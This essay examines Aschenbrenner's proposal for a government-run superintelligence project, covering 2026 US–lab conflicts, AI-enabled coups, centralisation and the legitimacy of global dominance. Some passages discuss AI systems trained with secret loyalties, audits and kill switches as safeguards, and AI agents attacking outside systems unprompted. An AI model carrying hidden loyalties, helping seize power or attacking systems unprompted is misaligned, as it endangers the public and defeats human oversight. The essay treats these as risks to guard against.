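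The government came closest to conscripting a laboratory in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use its software without its consent. Beginning three days later, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The court called the government's record justifying these steps "slim". The steps are hard to reconcile with a plan to bring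 the best laboratories together.

In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to *Is AI Too Important To Leave To Private Investors?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials months earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making stakes compulsory through a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Semafor described the administration's own talks as early, with no decision made. The prospect alarmed David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who warned against nationalisation, Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. By October, Ackerman (2026) was openly calling for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that the technology is too dangerous to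 stay in the hands of oligarchs.

A shareholding would not put the government in charge of training, and it could make officials less willing to slow down. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Export controls give the government more direct control. The Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's latest models around the end of June and lifted them a few days later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

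On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The new name covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), so an official title that uses it does not mean that anyone has built superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

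Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force is a policy committee and does not build models. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff and coordinates federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on the risks and planned a system for companies to report breaches and hacks, but discussed no new laws or rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

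Early in December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). This arrangement would resemble Aschenbrenner's secure site on a small scale, but the agency apparently had to ask for it, whereas the head of The Project could have ordered it. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

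Aschenbrenner was roughly right about the shocks he predicted. AI agents have attacked outside systems unprompted, and American agencies have accused Chinese companies of taking American capabilities on a large scale. The US government has a senior body for AI and has shown that it can coerce a laboratory. But the laboratories have not merged, Congress has not appropriated trillions, the laboratories' researchers do not work at a secure site, and no government official directs their training runs.

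Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to the end of 2028, and in his account the Manhattan Project also started weakly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed an advisory committee on uranium. Officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, after months of delay, and the committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort began in December 1941. The Super Intelligence Force may be a similar first step, but a government with no intention of going further might also set up such a committee.

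### A bomb or a general input

Critics of comparing AI to the atomic bomb, which had one use and one buyer, think AI is more like electricity, which businesses of every kind use to make other things. Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a capability that the public can use and improve.

If AI is a general input, a country gains most when its businesses and public services use it widely, and keeping the best models at a secret site would limit that use. Secrecy would also disrupt the funding for new models. The government paid for the Manhattan Project, but AI companies fund new models with investors' money and revenue from selling their current ones to the public. A government that took the best models off the market would have to replace much of that revenue.

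Officials would also struggle to know when to take over. The Trinity test of July 1945 showed that the atomic bomb worked, but AI improves gradually, and people disagree about which model is too dangerous to leave under private control.

Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which flourished once the military had what it needed. But nuclear power stations came after the bomb, whereas AI's civilian uses have come first, and whole industries would object if the government took them away. He could still be right about the last stage, because if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a government might well accept the economic cost of keeping it from civilians for a few years. The Manhattan Project is a much poorer guide to the years before that, when officials have to oversee a product that millions of people already use.

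### Who could refuse an order

Aschenbrenner's trust in American institutions is hard to reconcile with his warning that a dictator with robotic soldiers would not need anyone's obedience. He adds in a footnote that a laboratory's chief executive could stage a coup without its employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president in command of The Project would have the same advantages, and officers could not block illegal orders that did not have to go through them.

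Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this objection in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to that leader. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would remain when the army adopted them. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to plan a seizure of power, as if they had an enormous staff of strategists and hackers. The last danger is especially relevant to The Project, since secrecy would limit access to a small group. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and armies still consist mostly of people. How serious the danger becomes depends on how many of those people governments replace with AI, and how fast.

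The nuclear chain of command is also a strange model for restraint. Gibbons points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with this, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. This has not yet led to disaster, but a president gains nothing at home by launching a missile. Superintelligence could help a president every day, by monitoring opponents or planning election campaigns, so a president would be much more tempted to misuse it.

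Courts can restrain a government as long as officials obey them. Anthropic challenged its designation in court, and the government had to give its reasons. The court ruled on both sides' requests for judgment about six months after the designation. Judges can temporarily block a policy much sooner, but even short delays matter in an intelligence explosion.

Congress and the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid a repeat, so he suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials. That would at least stop a president from appointing just anyone. But senators question nominees before they hold power, and the instructions officials later give the AI systems matter most. A president can also add to the duties of someone already in office. Clayton had his Senate hearing for the intelligence post in July 2026, and Trump put him in charge of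 the Force in October.

### One project or several

Private laboratories pose some of the same dangers. A chief executive could train a secret loyalty into a model that the military later buys, or keep the strongest system for private use. But the executive has no army and must contend with the government and with competitors whose models are nearly as good. The Project would combine the best AI with the armed forces and remove the competitors.

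Forethought's *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) concludes that centralising would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. The effects on racing and security are less clear. A merger would end the race between American companies but might frighten China into racing harder. It would also leave fewer projects to secure, but each would be a more valuable target.

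Having several projects also means having more people who might try to seize power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each project's head has a 5 percent chance of trying. With one project, the chance of an attempt is 5 percent. With five, the chance that at least one head tries is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23 percent. Five projects are still safer if an attempt is less than about a fifth as likely to succeed when four rivals can resist it. That seems plausible while the rivals are close behind. It becomes much less so if one company starts an intelligence explosion a few months early and leaves the others far behind, which is the case that worries Aschenbrenner.

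Separate companies can also refuse the government. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 turned a disagreement about military use into a public dispute and a court case. Inside a merged project, the same objection might have stayed secret. But the refusal did not deprive the military of AI. Courthouse News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply a new internal military network. Having several suppliers restrains a government only if enough of them refuse the same thing.

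### Safeguards for a centralised project

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments adopt rules against AI systems helping anyone, including the people in charge of them, to seize power. Independent auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Several institutions, rather than one small group, would have access to the most powerful capabilities. In The Project, Congress and the courts might have AI as capable as the president's, and any change to the systems' instructions might need approval from more than one branch of government.

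The September accord covers little of this. It asks companies to admit outside evaluators, but it is voluntary, and a president could ignore the companies' promises when deciding how the government uses AI.

Auditing is the least dependable of these safeguards, because nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden loyalty. Rules against following illegal orders are difficult to apply because someone has to decide what is illegal, and a president can usually find a lawyer to approve an order. Clear cases would be easier to write down in advance. For example, the systems could refuse to help cancel an election, arrest legislators for their votes or defy a final court judgment, whoever gave the order.

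Congress would have the best chance of imposing safeguards on The Project before funding it. Aschenbrenner expects the effort to need trillions of dollars, which lawmakers could withhold until the safeguards were in place. Once a president had superintelligence and an automated army, threatening to cut off the money might no longer work.

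## Whether dominance over other nations won through AI can be legitimate

Congress could attach conditions to The Project's funding, and American voters could replace the president who ran it. People in other countries could do neither, although Aschenbrenner expects The Project to make rules for them too. The result would be hegemony, meaning dominance that lets one state or bloc set and enforce rules for the others. Such dominance could be achievable, and even do good, without being legitimate, because legitimacy depends on whether anyone could rightfully hold and use that much power.

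### The order after victory

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes an inner alliance to build superintelligence and a wider group of countries that share its benefits. The inner alliance would include Britain, where Google DeepMind is based; Japan and South Korea, for their part in the chip supply chain; and NATO members. His model is the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly signed in August 1943. They pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner expects a similar pact to provide "helpful checks and balances" on superintelligence.

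Aschenbrenner's models for the wider group are Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries renounced nuclear weapons. Members, which could include dictatorships, would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not use it offensively against them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on technology with both civilian and military uses.

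Under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would be offered non-interference only when it could no longer win. By then, he writes, the Chinese would know that "their only option is to come to the table". The offer might also dissuade China from a last-ditch attack on Western AI facilities. He notes that American military power ultimately backed the nuclear bargain, and he would have the United States enforce this one if necessary.

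### Three separate questions

People who argue about American dominance through AI are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether it would be better than the likely alternatives, whether the United States would acquire it rightfully, or whether the United States would exercise it rightfully. The answers can differ. A general who overthrows a murderous regime and governs well may improve the country without having any right to rule it, while an elected president who jails opponents is abusing power he gained rightfully.

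Aschenbrenner mostly addresses how American dominance compares with the alternatives. If the alternative is a permanent dictatorship run from Beijing, American dominance looks better, even to many people who would dislike it. It looks much worse if racing for it is likely to end in losing control of AI, or if an agreement could keep several powers in balance.

Inventing something first doesn't by itself wrong whoever comes second, but the AI race would put everyone at risk. If the United States lost control of its AI, people in Peru and Nigeria could die along with Americans, and nobody would have asked them whether the risk was worth taking. A defender of the race can reply that if the United States held back, they would face the risks of a Chinese race instead. That reply is fair if China is racing and won't stop, but the United States would then owe other countries the evidence for that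 judgement, and a secret project would find it hard to provide.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a useful starting point for judging the exercise of power. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which is different from a widespread belief that someone has that right. An institution can lack the right to rule even if it benefits everyone, but it doesn't have to be perfectly just to have it. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which has no army. A state able to disarm all the others should presumably have to meet a stricter standard.

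### Consent

Many governments would probably accept Aschenbrenner's bargain, but their consent would do little to legitimize it unless they could reasonably refuse. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak democracy's membership of the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary" because staying out would harm it so much. Staying outside a coalition that had superintelligence could be far more harmful.

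A patient who agrees to surgery because the alternative is death still consents freely, since the surgeon didn't cause the illness. That reasoning doesn't apply when whoever makes the offer also decides what happens to those who refuse. Aschenbrenner lists the promise not to attack among the benefits of joining, so a country that refused would have no such promise. Yet the UN Charter already forbids states to attack one another, and a state can't fairly demand something in return for meeting an obligation it already has.

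China would be even less free to refuse the offer, because Aschenbrenner would delay it until refusal was hopeless. He has a practical reason for waiting, since a rival that can still catch up may well say no. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority once controls were working. The Soviet Union, which would have had to accept the controls first, refused and tested its own bomb three years later. But a rival's consent is worth having because the rival could have refused.

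Buchanan and Keohane deny that governments which systematically violate their citizens' rights can confer legitimacy by consenting, and they would not give tyrannies a veto, so a Chinese refusal would not settle whether the coalition's dominance is legitimate. They normally require the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, though they don't think it is enough. The harder cases for Aschenbrenner are therefore democracies outside his inner alliance, such as Brazil. The coalition could make their consent freer by asking for it now, while they can still refuse, and by promising not to attack them whatever they answer.

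### A say in the rules

A government that consents to rules once may be bound by them for decades. Abizadeh (2008) argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* that the people a state coerces are entitled to take part in deciding how it uses its power. Coercion always intrudes on people's ability to direct their own lives, because it subjects them to another's will. A liberal might justify it by showing that the rules respect everyone's interests, but Abizadeh argues that a democrat must also let those subject to the rules participate as equals. Even good laws from an "enlightened autocrat" would therefore lack democratic legitimacy.

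Abizadeh applies this to borders, arguing that a state that keeps foreigners out by force owes them a justification through institutions in which both they and its citizens can take part. If he is right, the same would seem to apply to a ban on training AI models if the United States enforced it inside other countries. Indonesians would be subject to the ban but, unlike Americans, could not vote for the government enforcing it.

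Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, disagrees with this way of deciding who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to rule together. She thinks the state should set the limits of the demos, and that theories based on coercion neglect the conditions democracy needs. On her view, Americans would not have to give Indonesians a vote, but they would not gain authority over Indonesia either, because Indonesians have their own state through which to govern themselves.

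Another reply is that stopping a country from doing one dangerous thing is different from governing it. A country may stop its neighbour from releasing a plague without giving the neighbour a vote. This argument is strong for a ban on superintelligence that binds everyone, but weaker when the enforcer exempts itself and also decides which other technologies are too dangerous to share. Superintelligence would help with almost everything, so those decisions could affect another country's medicine, energy and manufacturing.

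Other countries could have a say in the rules, without a world election, through seats on the body that approves restrictions and a right to appeal to judges whom the United States did not appoint. Buchanan and Keohane think global democracy is not achievable for now, partly because no worldwide political community exists to support it.

### Freedom from domination

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), understands freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose kind master never whips him is still unfree, because the master could do so at any time. Pettit (2016) extends this idea to whole peoples in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, arguing that no other state, international agency or multinational company should dominate them.

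A decisive American advantage would put every other country in the position of a slave. The United States could easily disarm any of them, and they would depend on its goodwill even if it never did so. An American promise not to interfere would not change this unless someone could enforce it against the United States.

The United States can already defeat most countries, so by Pettit's standard the present world does badly too. But the United States still has to consider other nuclear powers, the reactions of its trading partners and the cost of a war. A decisive advantage would remove or weaken those restraints.

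It is less clear whether China's government could complain of domination. Pettit thinks only states that represent their people can validly complain of it, a view that *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes. Even if Pettit is right, the Chinese people would have a complaint of their own, because they did not choose the government in Beijing and would have no say in choosing the one in Washington.

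### Accountability and a way back

Holding an institution to account requires standards for it to meet, information about whether it meets them, and some penalty if it doesn't. Buchanan and Keohane add that it must answer to the right people. The World Bank has traditionally answered to its biggest donors, which does not ensure that it considers the people living under its rules. The Project would have the same fault because it would answer to the president and perhaps Congress. Foreigners would know little about a guarded site and could not punish whoever ran it.

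Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld the information outsiders need to judge it. Aschenbrenner wants secrecy to prevent theft, but the project could protect the model weights and still publish the rules its systems follow, explain its decisions and admit foreign inspectors.

Providing a way to undo the arrangement would be harder. Aschenbrenner values democracy because it lets people correct their mistakes, so by his own standard reversibility matters a great deal. A member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, but a country that left the AI bargain would have no superintelligence and would face a coalition that had it. Aschenbrenner proposes no exit clause or end date, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out the checks and balances.

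### The case for a democratic hegemon

Buchanan and Keohane leave room for a defence of Aschenbrenner. They accept that an institution could fail some of their requirements and still be legitimate if there were no workable alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it was able and willing to correct its faults. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, similarly argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds, even if they are neither democratic nor the result of a fair agreement. If either the United States or China is bound to dominate the world, it would be strange to insist that the United States, as the democracy, stand aside.

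Whether such dominance can be legitimate depends largely on whether one state is bound to dominate. Some country will always have the best AI, but having the best AI is very different from being able to disarm every other country. An American lead of seven or eight months doesn't show that a single winner is inevitable. If the United States could instead help preserve a balance of power, it could not justify dominance as necessary.

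The best precedent for the defence is the order the United States built after 1945. *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of G. John Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), describes it as both hegemonic and liberal. Washington provided security and open markets, worked within common rules and gave weaker states regular access to its decision-making. West Germany and Japan, its recent enemies, became partners and grew into two of the world's three largest economies. Countries in Western Europe, and later East Asia, largely chose to accept American leadership, so dominance can coexist with considerable consent.

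But the United States led a coalition against the Soviet Union and needed its partners. Ikenberry argues that it had less incentive to bind itself to common rules after the Soviet Union collapsed, and that this incentive grows again when it expects its power to decline. Superintelligence would weaken the incentive, because a country whose machines could supply its labour, weapons and research would need allies less than any previous hegemon did.

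Defenders also point out that voters can correct a democratic leader. This is a real advantage over China, but American voters will mostly correct what harms Americans. Their elections also protect foreigners only while the United States remains a democracy, and Aschenbrenner wants the government to run The Project "regardless of the Administration". Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leading state has a 1 percent chance each year of ceasing to be democratic. The chance that it does so within n years is

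1 − 0.99ⁿ

or about 10 percent over ten years and 39 percent over 50. If its advantage were permanent, the rest of the world could end up under the very kind of lasting dictatorship that the race was supposed to prevent, only run from Washington. An arrangement that the United States could not prolong by itself would greatly reduce that danger.

Aschenbrenner expects the inner allies to act as a check, but the history of the Quebec Agreement is discouraging. The agreement gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb, and Britain consented to its use in July 1945, before the attacks on Japan. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. It then built its own bomb, but a country with a decisive advantage in superintelligence might not allow an ally that remedy.

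Defenders note that nuclear arrangements are also unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. India has long called it discriminatory and has never signed, but most countries accept it, so inequality alone can't make an order illegitimate. However, the treaty commits the five to negotiate towards disarmament, and they have never formed one bloc. Moscow and Washington limited each other's power, and smaller states could sometimes turn to one for help against the other, which they couldn't do under a single hegemon.

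A last defence is that the United States would need such power only during the emergency. But a time limit is useful only if somebody other than the holder can enforce it. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months, and for centuries they stepped down, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life after his armies had defeated every rival.

### National security and international security

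Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism". Some critics who study international relations say he mistakes US national security for international security. Measures that make one country safer can frighten others into arming themselves or joining forces against it. Even when the United States had no equal, in 1998, it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. If its pursuit of dominance drove away allies and trading partners, it might have only the threat of force left to make other countries follow its safety rules.

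A decisive advantage might eventually end resistance, but weaker countries would then be secure only as long as the United States wanted them to be.

Drexel thinks clever nuclear diplomacy did more than nuclear superiority to help the United States prevail over the Soviet Union. Atoms for Peace made America look like the responsible superpower, and the Soviets had to spend heavily on reactors abroad to compete. Eisenhower offered the program after the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, so other countries could compare it with Moscow's offer, but in Aschenbrenner's order they would have no rival offer to consider.

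Allies have also resisted American dominance. During the dispute over the Iraq war, President Jacques Chirac of France said that "any community with only one dominant power is always a dangerous one". France belongs to NATO, so it would presumably be in Aschenbrenner's inner alliance. *Crisis of the Old Order* describes a widespread view that nobody elected the United States to its privileged position, or that only the Europeans and Japanese did, and not the countries now gaining power.

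Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, made a related complaint about Amodei's September 2026 essay in a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate, and he feared that such language would put pressure on America's democratic allies. He would start from what every country stands to lose, as the Cold War arms talks did. This is one person's opinion, but he identifies a practical drawback of presenting AI safety as a contest between democracies and dictatorships.

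### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes sharing control before anyone has superintelligence. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, and would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Other countries, including China, could buy in as ordinary members.

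The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, though companies that bought shares could not vote. The United States could therefore decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them.

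This is a much stronger check than a promise to consult allies, but it would weaken if companies bought the full 23 percent and the project counted only shares that could vote. The United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the votes. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, restrained only by the rule about founders.

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it did not train frontier models without permission and did not attack members. It would receive limited access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade, so refusing these terms would still be costly. The equity reserved for countries in good standing would give them little influence. Half of it would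 be divided equally among them and half by population, so India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would hold just under 1 percent of the project's total equity.

MacAskill admits that his list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and at risk of deadlock in the Security Council. A purely American project would have less bureaucracy but a greater risk of ending in dictatorship. He tentatively prefers the coalition because it might be the only realistic way to give other countries any control.

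Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. These measures would make a takeover harder, but the project must unlock a model to run it, and American soldiers could seize a data centre in the United States.

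The allies' best leverage is that the United States needs them now. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other things the chip industry needs. MacAskill suggests that they could threaten to withhold supplies unless Washington shared control. That threat would lose its force once AI could design and build the chip factories itself.

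His treaty would be provisional, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. He bases the plan on the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began in 1964 with an American majority and adopted permanent terms in 1973 that reduced American control. But communications satellites never gave the United States the power to disarm its partners. If the founders leave the final division of power until after AGI, the United States may no longer need its partners when they negotiate it.
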